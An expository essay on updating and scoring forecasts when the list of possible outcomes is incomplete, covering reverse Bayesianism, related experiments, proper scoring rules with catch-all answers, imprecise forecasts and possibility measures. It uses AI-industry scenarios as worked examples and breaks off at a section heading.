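When a forecaster splits an old answer into parts, the parts' probabilities must add up to the old answer's probability. If the forecaster learns to distinguish court orders from regulators' orders, their probabilities must add up to the old 62.5%. People often violate this standard for rational beliefs, as the experiments on unpacking showed.

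The rule does not determine ν, but as Karni and Vierø point out, ordinary Bayesian theory does not determine a person's starting probabilities either. A forecaster may find ν harder to choose, and estimates of the chance of novelty can supply it. Schipper shows that the two-parameter rule for new types, which gives such an estimate, also keeps the ratios between the probabilities of known types fixed when a new type appears, unlike Kuipers's rule.

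### Expecting to be surprised

A person in Karni and Vierø's first model always believes that her current list of possibilities is complete, however often her earlier lists have proved incomplete. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø 2014, published in a journal in 2017) adds a consequence called x, meaning "none of the above". The person assigns x a probability and a utility, which is higher if she finds the unknown exciting and lower if she fears it.

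They illustrate this with a choice between an established medicine and a newly approved one that works more often but may have side effects nobody has seen. Suppose the old medicine works 70% of the time and otherwise fails, while the new one works 75% of the time, fails 15% of the time and has an unknown side effect 10% of the time. If success is worth 1, failure 0 and the unknown side effect u, the new medicine is better when 0.75 + 0.1u > 0.7, or u > −0.5. A patient should therefore keep to the old medicine if the unknown side effect seems worse than failure by more than half the difference in value between failure and success.

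Karni and Vierø allow only bets that someone could settle afterwards. Someone can promise to deliver whatever new thing is discovered, but not to deliver "none of the above" if nothing new turns up.

A discovery can also change how much a person thinks she is missing. Explorers who found new regions of the Earth had less left to find, but the discovery of the structure of DNA showed biologists how much they still did not know. Suppose the forecaster gives 50% to a government order, 30% to a safety problem and 20% to "other", then thinks of the supply dispute and gives it 15%. If she thinks she has now found most of what was missing, "other" falls to 5% and the first two answers stay at 50% and 30%. If the dispute makes her suspect further causes of the same kind, she might leave "other" at 15%. The government order and the safety problem would then share the remaining 70% in their old ratio,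 at 43.75% and 26.25%.

### Ideas that change the old ratio

The rule's philosophical critics include Mahtani as well as Steele and Stefánsson, while Bradley, de Canson, Roussos, and Wenmackers and Romeijn have defended it (Schipper 2025, *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*). A forecasting example shows how the rule can fail.

The forecaster first thinks that a government order and a safety problem are equally likely causes of the halt. She then learns that government officials visited the company the day before. She thinks a visit had a 50% chance of happening if an order was coming and a 30% chance if the company had found a safety problem. By Bayes' theorem, the odds become 0.5 to 0.3, so she now gives the order a probability of 62.5% and the safety problem 37.5%.

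A colleague now tells her that companies sometimes invite government testers in to help when they find a serious problem, a possibility she had never considered. She supposes that companies do this in half of such cases, and that a visit is then 70% likely instead of 30%. The chance of a visit, given a safety problem, is now 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5, the same as for an order. She should therefore give each explanation a probability of 50%.

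The list of answers hasn't changed, because the colleague has only split "safety problem" into cases with and without invited testers. Reverse Bayesianism requires the two parts to add up to 37.5%. But that figure depended on her judgement of how well a safety problem would explain the visit, which she made without knowing the best explanation. She had underrated one answer, so the new idea changes the ratio.

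The rule can also be ambiguous. Suppose a forecaster knows of only two companies that could top a ranking, and gives Anthropic 62.5% and Moonshot, a Chinese company, 37.5%. For her, "Moonshot comes first" and "a Chinese company comes first" are the same event. Then she hears of Alibaba, another Chinese company, and gives it 20%.

| What she keeps fixed | Anthropic | Moonshot | Alibaba | Any Chinese company |
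|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of Anthropic to Moonshot | 50% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Ratio of Anthropic to Chinese companies | 62.5% | 17.5% | 20% | 37.5% |

She cannot keep both ratios, and which one she should keep depends on why she gave Moonshot 37.5%. If she had studied Moonshot's models, the first row makes more sense and Alibaba is an expansion. If she had judged the strength of China's AI industry as a whole, the second row makes more sense and she should split the Chinese share.

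Schipper offers a different kind of counterexample, in which a person is unsure of her own probabilities. She is 90% confident in a model that gives two outcomes equal probability and 10% confident in one that makes the first outcome twice as likely as the second. She acts on whichever model she considers most probable, so she treats the outcomes as equally likely. A new idea then splits the first model into ten versions at 9% each but leaves the second as a single version at 10%. The second model is now more probable than any version of the first, so she switches to it, and her ratio for the two outcomes changes from 1:1 to 2:1.

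This result depends on her picking one model. If she averaged the two models, the first outcome would have a probability of 51.7% both before and after the new idea. The example is therefore weak for a forecaster who averages. It is a better warning about teams that adopt the scenario with the most support, since splitting a popular scenario can leave a less popular one in front.

### Separating the idea from the news

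Defenders can answer the example of the invited testers by dividing it into two steps. In *Unforeseen Evidence*, a person who becomes aware of something first enlarges her list of possibilities, keeping the old probability ratios, and then conditions on what she learned from the experience. On this account, the colleague gave the forecaster a concept (companies can invite testers) and a fact (they often do), and only the fact changes the ratio. Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, similarly model disclosures that can both inform and widen awareness. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended the original theory so that a discovery can also rule out some of the old possibilities.

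Who raises a new possibility can also be informative. A company with a safety problem to hide has a motive to talk about its supplier, so a forecaster who knows this should not lower the probabilities of both old answers in proportion. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) addresses this objection for negotiations and similar settings by applying the proportional rule only to old possibilities that the newly aware person cannot rule out, given what the other side would want to reveal.

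The division into two steps makes the theory consistent but is hard to apply. The forecaster never had the idea of invited testers without some opinion about how common they are. And if every change in a ratio counts as the effect of some information, no example could refute the rule. The division is useful in practice because it prompts a forecaster to ask what she learned besides the concept.

Pettigrew asks whether the arguments that justify conditionalisation also justify a particular rule for awareness growth. He finds that they support several different rules, some too weak and others too strong. He concludes that rationality constrains how people respond to a new idea much less than how they respond to new evidence.

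A betting example shows why the constraint is weaker. Suppose the forecaster pays 62.5 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a government order caused the halt, with a refund if the cause was neither an order nor a safety problem. After hearing about the invited testers, she values the ticket at 50 cents and sells it on the same refund terms. If either of the old causes is right, she loses 12.5 cents. A bookmaker could exploit her this way only by knowing beforehand whether her price would rise or fall. She could not have revealed this, because her plans could not cover a possibility she had not thought of. The betting argument therefore rules out only predictable changes in a ratio.

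### Do people keep the ratios fixed?

Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, tested the rule on 344 people in Germany. Each session began with an urn of 24 balls worth 80 tokens each and 36 worth 190 each, but the participants did not know these numbers. They watched 20 draws and estimated the probability of each prize, and were paid so that honest estimates were in their interest. The researchers then revealed a second urn containing 15 balls with a new prize, emptied it into the first, and asked the participants to estimate the probabilities again.

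The true probabilities of the two old prizes fell from 40% and 60% to 32% and 48%, with 20% going to the new prize, so the ratio between the old prizes stayed at 0.67. Participants' average estimates for the old prizes fell by 8 to 10 points and 11 to 14 points, depending on the version of the experiment, close to the correct 8 and 12. In conference slides, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2023) report that the average change in the estimated ratio was less than 0.04 in each of the four versions. A statistical test rejected a constant ratio in one version.

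Individual responses varied more than the averages show. Only 68 of the 343 people whose ratios the researchers could compare kept theirs exactly constant, and the others moved it up or down, usually by a little. The result shows that people had no strong tendency to err in either direction, not that they followed the rule. The task was also unusually favourable to the rule, because everyone could see that the old balls were still in the urn. Becker and colleagues say that any rational person would have kept the ratio constant in such a case. Forecasters can rarely see that a new possibility leaves the old evidence unchanged.

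The experiment again showed how little probability people leave for what they haven't seen. In two versions, the researchers warned participants that they might add new prizes at any point. Even so, 182 of 193 people gave the two known prizes probabilities that added up to 100%.

In a second experiment, 174 people drew 30 marbles from each of four computer-simulated urns. After every draw, they estimated how many marbles in the urn were of each colour they had seen and how many were of any other colour. The ratios between known colours again showed no systematic change when a new colour appeared. These participants did leave room for surprises, because they had to give an explicit estimate for unseen colours, and about a third still expected further colours after 30 draws. When a new colour appeared, their combined estimate for it and the remaining unseen colours was higher than their previous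 estimate for all unseen colours. Becker and colleagues attribute the increase to unpacking, but part of it is reasonable because drawing a new colour is evidence that such marbles are common.

Constant ratios in these experiments could also mean that people don't rethink old estimates. Becker (2023), in *Elicitation of beliefs in light of decision environment changes*, therefore designed a follow-up in which the urn's contents might change partway through. One group of participants knew only that a change was possible, and another also knew that the new urn would have five equally common colours. Keeping the ratio constant gives the wrong answer here. Suppose someone in the second group has estimated 62.5% red and 37.5% blue and then draws a green marble. If the urn is the old one, she now estimates 50% red, 30% blue and 20% green. If it is the new one, each colour has 20%. If she thinks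 the two urns are equally likely, she should estimate 35% red and 25% blue, which lowers the ratio of red to blue from 1.67 to 1.4.

Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2025), in *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events*, report that people kept the ratios roughly fixed when the new world contained parts of the old one, but eventually abandoned their old model when a complete change was possible. Before applying the fixed-ratio rule to AI, a forecaster has to judge which case applies. A new competitor in a ranking adds a possibility to the existing model, while a new training method that makes the current leaders' advantages worthless may require a new model.

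### Acting on a list that may be incomplete

Someone who knows that her list of outcomes may be incomplete still has to act. In Karni and Vierø's theory, she chooses as usual, with a single probability and a single utility for the unknown. Other theories give her a range of probabilities, because she knows that something is missing but not how much. When the range is wide, she can be cautious and choose the option whose effects she understands better, or she can suspend judgement about which option is better.

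Suppose a foundation is choosing between two AI projects, X and Y. The outcomes it can name have a total probability of 90%, and in those X does 10 units more good than Y. In the remaining 10%, which covers effects nobody has thought of, X does d units more good, where d may be negative. The expected advantage of X is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1d = 9 + 0.1d. If the foundation estimates d = 0 because unknown effects are as likely to favour one project as the other, X's advantage is 9. If all values of d from −50 to 50 seem reasonable, the advantage is between 4 and 14, so X is still better. If the range is −200 to 200, the advantage is between −11 and 29, and the calculation does not settle the choice.

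In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, the third post in a series, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that people who want to do the most good for everyone have never thought of many of the futures that matter to their choice. He also argues that they cannot trust their intuitive comparisons to allow for those futures precisely enough. He proposes a version of expected value that accounts for this unawareness, but argues that altruists cannot use it to rank their strategies and should therefore suspend judgement.

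The argument depends on how large the unnamed effects could be compared with the named ones. In the example, X is better unless d is below −90. A company deciding whether to insure against a halt next quarter can often rule out a figure that extreme, because it cares about its own losses over a few months, but someone who counts the welfare of everyone who will ever live cannot easily do so. A reader can therefore accept DiGiovanni's argument about altruism and still think most forecasts are useful for ordinary decisions.

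Critics dispute different steps of DiGiovanni's argument. *The Train to Arbitraryland* argues that it is unclear when someone's understanding is detailed enough to trust a best guess and when it is so coarse that they must suspend judgement. It also rejects the most radical reading of his claim, which allows no exceptions. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* accepts that unawareness is a serious challenge but traces the problem to the attempt to add up everyone's expected welfare, and recommends starting from the reasons for and against particular actions. This makes the task manageable, but a defender of DiGiovanni can ask why the reasons people know about should decide the matter if unknown ones might outweigh them. In a later post, *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni divides his argument into three premises so that critics can say which one they reject.

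The vagueness of the line is a good objection to a general policy of suspending judgement, but it does not show that a best guess is reliable in any particular case. A decision maker can calculate how bad the unnamed effects would have to be to reverse the choice (−90 in the example), then check whether the record of similar decisions makes effects that bad plausible.

### A procedure for forecasters

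Suppose a forecaster initially gave a probability of one third each to a government order, a safety problem and a catch-all, "other". She then learned of the officials' visit, which she thought had a 50% chance of happening under an order, 30% under a safety problem and 20% under "other". Her probabilities for the three explanations therefore became 50%, 30% and 20%. A colleague now suggests that the company may have stopped because it is negotiating a merger. She can revise her forecast in four steps.

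1. *Write down the old probabilities and the reasons for them.* She needs the reasons to tell which ratios rest on evidence that the new idea might affect. It is also easy to imagine, after hearing of the merger, that she had half expected it.

2. *Classify the change.* "Other" already covers a merger, so this is a splitting, and at first the merger takes its share from the 20%. Without a catch-all, it would be an expansion, and she would choose a probability ν for the merger and multiply each old probability by 1 − ν.

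3. *Check whether the idea changes the old ratios.* She goes back over each piece of evidence and asks whether she would have read it in the same way if she had thought of a merger from the start. She also asks whether the colleague told her any facts, and whether the colleague has a motive. Here, merger talks could easily bring officials to the company's offices, so she raises the chance of a visit under "other" from 20% to 40%. The probabilities become 0.5/1.2, 0.3/1.2 and 0.4/1.2, or about 42%, 25% and 33%. The ratio between the order and the safety problem is still 5 to 3, but the idea has raised the catch-all from 20% to 33%. If she simply took the merger's share out of the old 20%, she would miss this.

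4. *Redistribute, and estimate the catch-all again.* She divides the 33% between the merger and whatever is still unnamed. Naming one missing cause is not a reason to let the catch-all shrink to almost nothing. In Becker and colleagues' second experiment, people usually lowered their estimate for unseen colours after seeing a new one, but a surprise can also be evidence of more to come. Take the record of 20 incidents of six types from the earlier example, with θ = 1 and α = 0.3. If the next incident is of a new type, the two-parameter rule raises the chance that the one after it will also be new, from 13.3% to 14.1%.

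## Scoring forecasts when the list was incomplete

If the list has a catch-all for unlisted outcomes, a proper scoring rule still gives forecasters their best expected score when they report their true probabilities. But the score depends on how finely the question writer divided the outcomes, and dividing them differently can change which of two forecasters scores better. If the list has no catch-all, forecasters cannot report the probability they give to unlisted outcomes, and their best report depends on how they are scored if the actual outcome is not listed.

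### What a catch-all protects

Suppose a forecaster gives A 50%, B 30% and everything else 20%. With "Other" on the list, exactly one of the three answers must be correct, so the usual proof applies and the forecaster does best by reporting 50, 30 and 20.

*Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (de Punder, Diks and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that covers the general case. The method merges all outcomes outside a region of interest into one, which statisticians call *censoring*, and applies any strictly proper scoring rule to the merged forecast. Forecasters still get their best expected score only by honestly reporting the probability of each outcome inside the region and the total probability outside it.

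However, the guarantee covers only the list as written. Two forecasters who give "Other" the same total probability get the same score, even if one thinks it will almost certainly be a merger and the other has no idea what it will be. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) describes the same limit for studies that stop observing at a fixed time, which are similar to Metaculus questions with open-ended date ranges.

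### One pair of forecasts, two winners

Forecaster 1 gives A 50%, B 30% and Other 20%. Forecaster 2 gives A 40%, B 20% and Other 40%. Then D happens, which was not on the list. Forecaster 2 gets the better score because they gave Other twice as much probability.

Now suppose the question writer had listed D separately from the start. With the same beliefs as before, Forecaster 1 would have split the 20% into 5% for D and 15% for the rest, and Forecaster 2 would have split the 40% into 4% for D and 36% for the rest.

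| Score | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score, "Other" whole | −1.61 | −0.92 | Forecaster 2 |
| Log score, "Other" split | −3.00 | −3.22 | Forecaster 1 |
| Brier score, "Other" whole | 0.98 | 0.56 | Forecaster 2 |
| Brier score, "Other" split | 1.265 | 1.251 | Forecaster 2 |

The log score changes winners because D's probability is the probability of "Other" times D's share of it, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum:

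ln P(D) = ln P(Other) + ln P(D, given Other).

For Forecaster 1 this is ln 0.20 + ln 0.25 = −1.61 − 1.39, and for Forecaster 2 it is ln 0.40 + ln 0.10 = −0.92 − 2.30. Forecaster 2 was better at expecting a surprise, but Forecaster 1 was better at guessing which surprise it would be. Scoring with the short list tests only the first ability, while scoring with the longer list tests both.

Both rankings are valid, but they suit different purposes. A company deciding how much money to hold in reserve for unexpected events should prefer Forecaster 2. If it were deciding whether to prepare for D, Forecaster 1 would have been slightly more useful.

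More data would not always settle which forecaster is better, because the answer can depend on which outcomes are listed. De Punder and colleagues give an example in which Jim draws a ball from a vase with one silver, two orange and three blue balls, and wins a car if it is silver. Jim guesses that the vase holds one silver, four orange and one blue. Pam guesses two silver, one orange and three blue. If draws are scored on all three colours, Pam's average log score is better than Jim's by about 0.20. If the list has only "silver" and "not silver", Jim's forecast is exactly right and his average score is better by 0.07. Pam also has the better Brier score on the three-colour list, and Jim has the better one on the two-outcome list.

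### Why the log score and the Brier score disagree

A scoring rule is *local* if it depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that happened. According to *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry, 2011), the log score is the only proper local rule for lists of more than two outcomes, apart from versions of it made by multiplying by a positive number or adding an amount that does not depend on the forecast.

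For smooth rules, a short argument shows why. Let f(q) be the score for having given probability q to whatever happened. If honesty is best, a forecaster cannot gain by moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another, so for any two answers with believed probabilities p₁ and p₂,

p₁ f′(p₁) = p₂ f′(p₂).

With three or more answers, p₁ can stay fixed while p₂ varies. Therefore p f′(p) must equal the same number k for every p, so f(p) is k ln p plus a constant. With only two answers, p₂ is always 1 − p₁, so the condition is weaker and other rules, including the Brier score, also satisfy it.

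Splitting an answer that did not happen leaves the log score unchanged, because that score is local. It improves the Brier score, because several small probabilities have a smaller sum of squares than one large one. In the example above, Forecaster 2 wins on the split list by only 0.014, after being penalized for putting 36% on a single wrong answer. If the writer had divided that remainder into two equally likely parts, Forecaster 2 would have won by 0.067, with scores of 1.186 and 1.254. The margin therefore depends on how the writer divides answers that did not happen.

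Removing a wrong answer can also worsen a Brier score. Suppose a forecaster gives a government order 1/7, a safety problem 3/7 and a shortage of money 3/7, and the truth is a government order. Evidence then rules out the shortage, and the forecaster correctly scales up the other two to 1/4 and 3/4. The log score improves from −1.95 to −1.39, but the Brier score worsens from 1.102 to 1.125 because the remaining wrong answer now has a probability of 3/4. Cases like this are awkward for the accuracy-first programme in philosophy, whose basic norm, according to *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress* (Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson, 2024), is to minimise the Brier score.

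Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, points out that strictly proper rules always agree that a perfect forecast is best, but can rank imperfect forecasts differently. Du recommends always including the log score, which can be interpreted directly in terms of probability and never gives a better score to a forecast that assigned less probability to what happened.

That is a good reason to use the log score on lists with a catch-all, because the way wrong answers are divided then cannot affect anyone's result. Splitting the answer that did happen still can, as D showed. The log score also heavily penalizes giving the catch-all a very small probability if it then happens. A forecaster who gives "Other" 1% gets −4.61 if it happens, and one who gives it 0.1% gets −6.91, although few people can tell those probabilities apart. Under the Brier score, the two forecasters would get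 almost the same result.

### Comparing scores from short and long lists

Scores from lists of different lengths are hard to compare. A forecaster who knows nothing and gives each answer the same probability gets a log score of −1.39 on a list of four and −3.00 on a list of twenty. The corresponding Brier scores are 0.75 and 0.95. An average log score of −1.5 on long lists may therefore show more knowledge than −1.2 on short ones. Metaculus's scores are all types of log score, according to the Alignment Forum's *Scoring Rules*, and Metaculus adjusts for the number of options.

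The Brier score's incentive for honest reporting also shrinks towards zero as the list gets finer, as De Haan (2020) proves in *Eliciting belief distributions using a random two-level partitioning of the state space*. Suppose a forecaster thinks all the answers are equally likely, but reports 1.5 times the probability they believe for half of the answers and 0.5 times for the rest. This worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0625 on a list of four, but by only 0.0025 on a list of 100. The expected log score falls by 0.144 in both cases.

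De Haan's remedy is to pay forecasters according to a random regrouping of the answers. After the forecaster reports probabilities, the organiser draws groups of answers at random and divides each into smaller groups. Once the correct answer is known, the organiser finds the group that contains it and checks which of its smaller groups the forecaster considered most likely. If the correct answer is in that smaller group, the forecaster wins a fixed prize. Forecasters don't know beforehand which comparisons will count, so they have a reason to be accurate about all of them.

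With only three answers, the incentive to report honestly is weak. In a simplified version with one round of grouping, a forecaster who believes 45%, 30% and 25% wins the prize 58% of the time by reporting honestly, and 56% of the time by reporting 56%, 20% and 24%. Other dishonest reports win just as often as the honest one, because they lead to the same choices between groups. In De Haan's simulations, the method gives stronger incentives than the Brier score when there are many answers. It needs a complete list, so a question about AI would have to include the catch-all as one of the answers to regroup.

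### When the truth is not on the list

Suppose the list has only A and B, and the platform requires their probabilities to add up to 100%. Forecaster 1 thinks A has a 50% chance, B has 30%, and something unlisted has 20%. Forecaster 2 thinks the chances are 40%, 20% and 40%. The probabilities they should report depend on what the platform does if the actual outcome isn't on the list.

The platform might score nobody, as happens after an annulment. Let pᵢ be the believed probability of listed answer i, u the believed probability of something unlisted, and S(q, i) the score for report q if answer i happens. The expected score is

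Σ pᵢ S(q, i) = (1 − u) × Σ [pᵢ / (1 − u)] S(q, i).

The factor 1 − u does not depend on the report. The sum after it is the expected score of someone who believes pᵢ / (1 − u), so reporting pᵢ / (1 − u) is best under any strictly proper rule. Forecaster 1 should report 62.5% and 37.5%, and Forecaster 2 should report 66.7% and 33.3%. These are the conditional probabilities of each answer if the truth is on the list. Forecaster 1's unconditional probability for A is 50%, so anyone who reads the 62.5% as unconditional overestimates it by 12.5 points.

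If the platform instead applies the Brier score and counts every listed answer as wrong, the best report adds an equal share of the missing probability to each answer:

qᵢ = pᵢ + u/n,

where n is the number of listed answers. Forecaster 1 should now report 60% and 40%, and so should Forecaster 2. The two disagree by 20 points about the chance of a surprise, and their best reports are identical.

The log score does no better here. A forecaster who thinks an unlisted outcome is possible has an expected score of minus infinity whatever they report, so the score gives them no reason to report honestly.

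Letting the probabilities add up to less than 100% does not solve the problem by itself. Suppose the platform records ln q when a listed answer happens and 0 otherwise. Forecaster 1 expects a score of −0.71 from honestly reporting 50% and 30%, and −0.53 from scaling them up to 62.5% and 37.5%, so the rule rewards hiding the 20% left for unlisted answers. Holzmann and Klar (2016) explain in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* that a log score weighted in this way favours forecasts that put too much probability on the region it counts. They also show that the conditional version, which rescales the listed probabilities to 100% before scoring them, is proper but does not distinguish forecasts whose listed probabilities differ only by a constant factor. For example, reporting 50% and 30% gets the same score as reporting 25% and 15%.

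Their remedy is to add another proper score for the yes/no question of whether the truth will be on the list. With log scores, Forecaster 1 gets ln 0.625 + ln 0.8 = ln 0.5 if A happens, and ln 0.2 if the truth is unlisted. A catch-all would give the same scores. The method therefore also works for forecasters who publish the 80% and the 62.5% separately.

Holzmann and Klar also discuss a milder rule that Pelenis proposed in 2014. Let T be the total probability that the forecaster puts on listed answers. The score, where higher is better, is

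- ln q + 1 − T if a listed answer with probability q happens,
- −T if the truth is unlisted.

The expected score is the sum of pᵢ ln qᵢ, plus 1 − u, minus T. Its slope with respect to qᵢ is pᵢ/qᵢ − 1, which is zero only when qᵢ = pᵢ. Forecasters can therefore leave probability unassigned, and they do best when the amount they leave equals the probability they give to outcomes not on the list. The table compares the three rules.

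| Rule | A happens: Forecaster 1 | A happens: Forecaster 2 | Unlisted outcome: Forecaster 1 | Unlisted outcome: Forecaster 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional log score only | −0.47 | −0.41 | no score | no score |
| Conditional log score plus yes/no log score | −0.69 | −0.92 | −1.61 | −0.92 |
| Pelenis's rule | −0.49 | −0.52 | −0.80 | −0.60 |

Under the conditional score, Forecaster 2 beats Forecaster 1 when A happens, despite giving A a lower probability. Under Pelenis's rule, a forecaster can lose at most 1 point to an unlisted outcome, even after giving such outcomes zero probability. This cap avoids scores of minus infinity, but it also reduces the penalty for ignoring surprises.

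Leaving out the yes/no part also discards evidence about who is the better forecaster. Suppose two people always agree on the ratio of A to B, but one leaves 20% for unlisted outcomes and the other leaves 40%. Their conditional scores will be identical on every question. If unlisted outcomes happen 20% of the time, the yes/no log score favours the first person by 0.09 per question on average. Over 50 questions this adds up to about 4.6, which corresponds to odds of nearly 100 to 1. De Punder and colleagues prove more generally that the most powerful test of which of two forecasts is right about a region of interest uses the merged forecasts, and that a test based on conditional forecasts is weaker.

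### Splitting the catch-all afterwards

In the example with two winners, both forecasters chose their probabilities for D before it happened. If the platform splits "Other" only after D happens, nobody has reported a probability for D, so the platform has to invent one.

A scorer could credit all forecasters with the same share of the probability they gave "Other", say a quarter. Under the log score, this adds ln 0.25, or about −1.39, to everyone's score. Because this deduction does not depend on what they reported, forecasters still get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and the ranking on that question does not change. But anyone who gave "Other" a lot of probability now expects a worse score, and may prefer questions where surprises are less likely.

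The same split is more harmful under the Brier score. Suppose forecasters know that the platform will use the original list if A or B happens, and will credit a quarter of "Other" to any unlisted outcome that happens. Forecaster 1, who believes the probabilities of A, B and "Other" are 50%, 30% and 20%, gets the best expected score by reporting about 54.7%, 34.7% and 10.5%, which shifts almost half of the probability of "Other" to A and B.

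Asking forecasters afterwards how much of their "Other" they had meant for D is no better, because they always score best by answering "all of it". A platform that decides whether to split "Other" after seeing the forecasts can also choose which forecaster scores higher. Under the log score, using the shares the forecasters had truly meant for D, Forecaster 2 scores higher if "Other" is kept whole and Forecaster 1 scores higher if it is split.

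A related mistake is to judge forecasters only on the questions that ended in a surprise. After an unexpected event in AI, people tend to praise whoever gave "something else" the most probability. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) analyses this habit for extreme events such as storms. If people judge forecasts only when a certain kind of outcome occurs, forecasters have a reason to exaggerate its probability, even if the score is proper.

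Suppose surprises happen on 20% of questions, and forecasters say only how likely a surprise is. On the questions that end in a surprise, someone who always says 90% gets a log score of −0.11, and someone who always says 20% gets −1.61. Over all questions, the 90% forecaster averages −1.86 and the 20% forecaster averages −0.50. A platform should therefore fix the level of detail before the question opens and score every forecast on the question, whatever the outcome.

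### Reporting a range

All these rules require an exact probability for the unlisted outcomes, but a forecaster may not have one. They might believe only that the chance of an unlisted outcome is between 10% and 30%. Theorists call this an *imprecise* forecast and represent it as a set of probability distributions.

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for such forecasts, and that any merely proper one gives every report the same score. They require an honest range to do at least as well as any other report at every probability inside it. A yes/no question shows why this is too much to ask:

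1. The report "anywhere from 0 to 100%" earns one fixed score for "yes" and another for "no". Its expected score therefore follows a straight line as the probability of "yes" rises from 0 to 1.
2. Someone who believes exactly 20% must do at least as well by reporting 20% as by reporting the full range.
3. Someone who believes the full range must do at least as well by reporting it, even if the true probability is 20%. So at 20%, the two reports must have the same expected score.
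4. The same holds at every other probability, so the expected score for honest exact reports also follows the straight line.

A strictly proper rule needs a curve that bends upward, because a straight line is its own tangent everywhere and gives every report the same score. Singh and colleagues cite impossibility results from 2012, 2015 and 2017. One of these showed that any workable rule must weaken the incentive for honesty or let some exact forecasts beat imprecise ones whatever happens. Such rules can reward false precision. The philosopher Jason Konek has argued that this reflects the nature of imprecise belief, so a cleverer formula could not remove it.

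Singh and colleagues get around this result by involving the person who will use the forecast. Suppose a company sets aside a fraction x of its budget for unlisted problems. It loses (1 − x)² if one occurs and x² if none does, so its expected loss is smallest when x equals the probability of an unlisted problem. The forecaster receives a share of the company's payoff.

If the company announces that it will use the middle of any range, a forecaster who believes 10% to 30% gains nothing by reporting the range, because a plain "20%" leads to the same decision. If it announces that it will prepare for the worst case, a plain "30%" leads to the same decision as the range. Both rules are proper but not strictly proper.

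The company can instead wait for the report and then pick a point in the range at random. The forecaster knows the odds of each point but not which one the company will pick. If every point is equally likely, someone who believes 10% to 30% but reports 20% loses about 0.0033 on average, and the honest range is the only report that loses nothing. Singh and colleagues prove that their randomised rule is strictly proper as long as every way of weighting the range has some chance of being chosen. The company also needs a different best action for each probability, because a choice between preparing and not preparing would reveal only which side of a threshold the forecast is on.

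The incentive is small, and it depends on a strong assumption that the forecaster judges each possible draw by the probability that the draw picks out. If she privately settles on 20% instead, reporting the range worsens her score by 0.0033, so she will report 20%. The method measures how useful the range is for a particular decision, so it would not suit a public leaderboard, which needs a score that works without knowing the decision. It also leaves the list incomplete, because a range for "Other" expresses doubt about a number without adding any outcomes.

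### Probabilities that need not add up

A forecaster might give 50:50 odds both for a coin that someone has flipped a hundred times and for a match between obscure teams that have never met. Probabilities cannot show the difference between these forecasts, so *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps* (Lawson, 2026) uses *possibilities*. Each outcome gets a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (entirely plausible), and the numbers need not add up to 1. A group of outcomes is as possible as its most possible member. The gap between the highest number on the list and 1 measures the forecaster's ignorance.

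Suppose a forecaster is explaining why a company stopped releasing models, and assigns a possibility of 0.6 to a government order, 0.3 to a safety problem and 0.15 to a shortage of money. Dividing each by the highest gives relative possibilities of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Lawson's scorecard has five numbers.

| Measure | How to calculate it | If the reason is a government order | If it is a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
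| Depth of truth | Relative possibility of what happened | 1 | 0.25 |
| Diffuseness | Average relative possibility on the list | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Support margin | Depth of truth minus diffuseness | 0.42 | −0.33 |
| Ignorance | 1 minus the highest possibility | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Conditional necessity | 1 minus the highest relative possibility among the other answers | 0.5 | 0 |

The scorecard separates two kinds of failure that a single score can mix up. In one of Lawson's invented weather examples, a cautious forecast with an ignorance of 0.45 picks the right category and has a support margin of +0.56. In another, a forecast with an ignorance of only 0.15 rules out the storm that then happens, and has a support margin of −0.20.

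Possibilities also avoid one problem with splitting answers. If the forecaster divides "government order" into court, regulator and legislature, each with a possibility of 0.6, the possibility of the whole stays at 0.6. The scorecard still depends on the list, though. Adding three absurd answers with a possibility of zero lowers the diffuseness from 0.58 to 0.29 and raises the support margin for a government order from 0.42 to 0.71, even though the forecaster has learned nothing. Lawson leaves open whether the five numbers reward honest forecasts, so they are better suited to diagnosing problems in forecasts than to awarding prizes.

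Lawson also converts possibilities into probabilities so that people can use the log score. The 0.4 of ignorance becomes a 40% share called "unsure", and the remaining 60% is divided among the listed answers in proportion to their possibilities, which gives about 34%, 17% and 9%. If the reason is a government order, the log score is −1.07. Without the "unsure" share, the probability would have been 57% and the score −0.56. Admitting this much ignorance lowers the score by 0.51 (ln 0.6 = −0.51), whichever listed answer happens. Because "unsure" can never be the outcome, a forecaster who cares only about this score should always claim to have no ignorance.

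Lawson acknowledges that the conversion assumes the outcome is always on the list, and that without this assumption "unsure" would have to count as correct when the outcome is not listed. Forecasters would then have a reason to report "unsure" honestly, but it would be a catch-all with an ordinary probability. The distinction between the coin and the match would disappear again, because a forecaster could give "unsure" 40% after a long record of surprises or with no record at all.

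Ignorance may still be worth collecting even if it isn't scored. Lawson suggests checking whether forecasts with high ignorance have lower support margins than other forecasts, and says the measure may carry no information if they don't. His own illustrations use 800 simulated days in which he set ignorance higher for rarer kinds of weather, so we still need to test whether real forecasters know when they are ignorant.

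## Adding an outcome while a question is open

A forecasting question can stay open for years, and in that time an outcome that nobody listed can become one of the most likely. Suppose a question asks which company's AI model will top a ranking at the end of the year, and the list has Anthropic at 50%, OpenAI at 30% and "Other" at 20%. Then Moonshot releases a strong model. If the organiser doesn't change the list, a Moonshot win counts as "Other", and readers never see a separate probability for Moonshot. If the organiser adds Moonshot, bets already placed on "Other" no longer cover it, so the people who made them lose out unless the platform compensates them.

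### Manifold copies the shares

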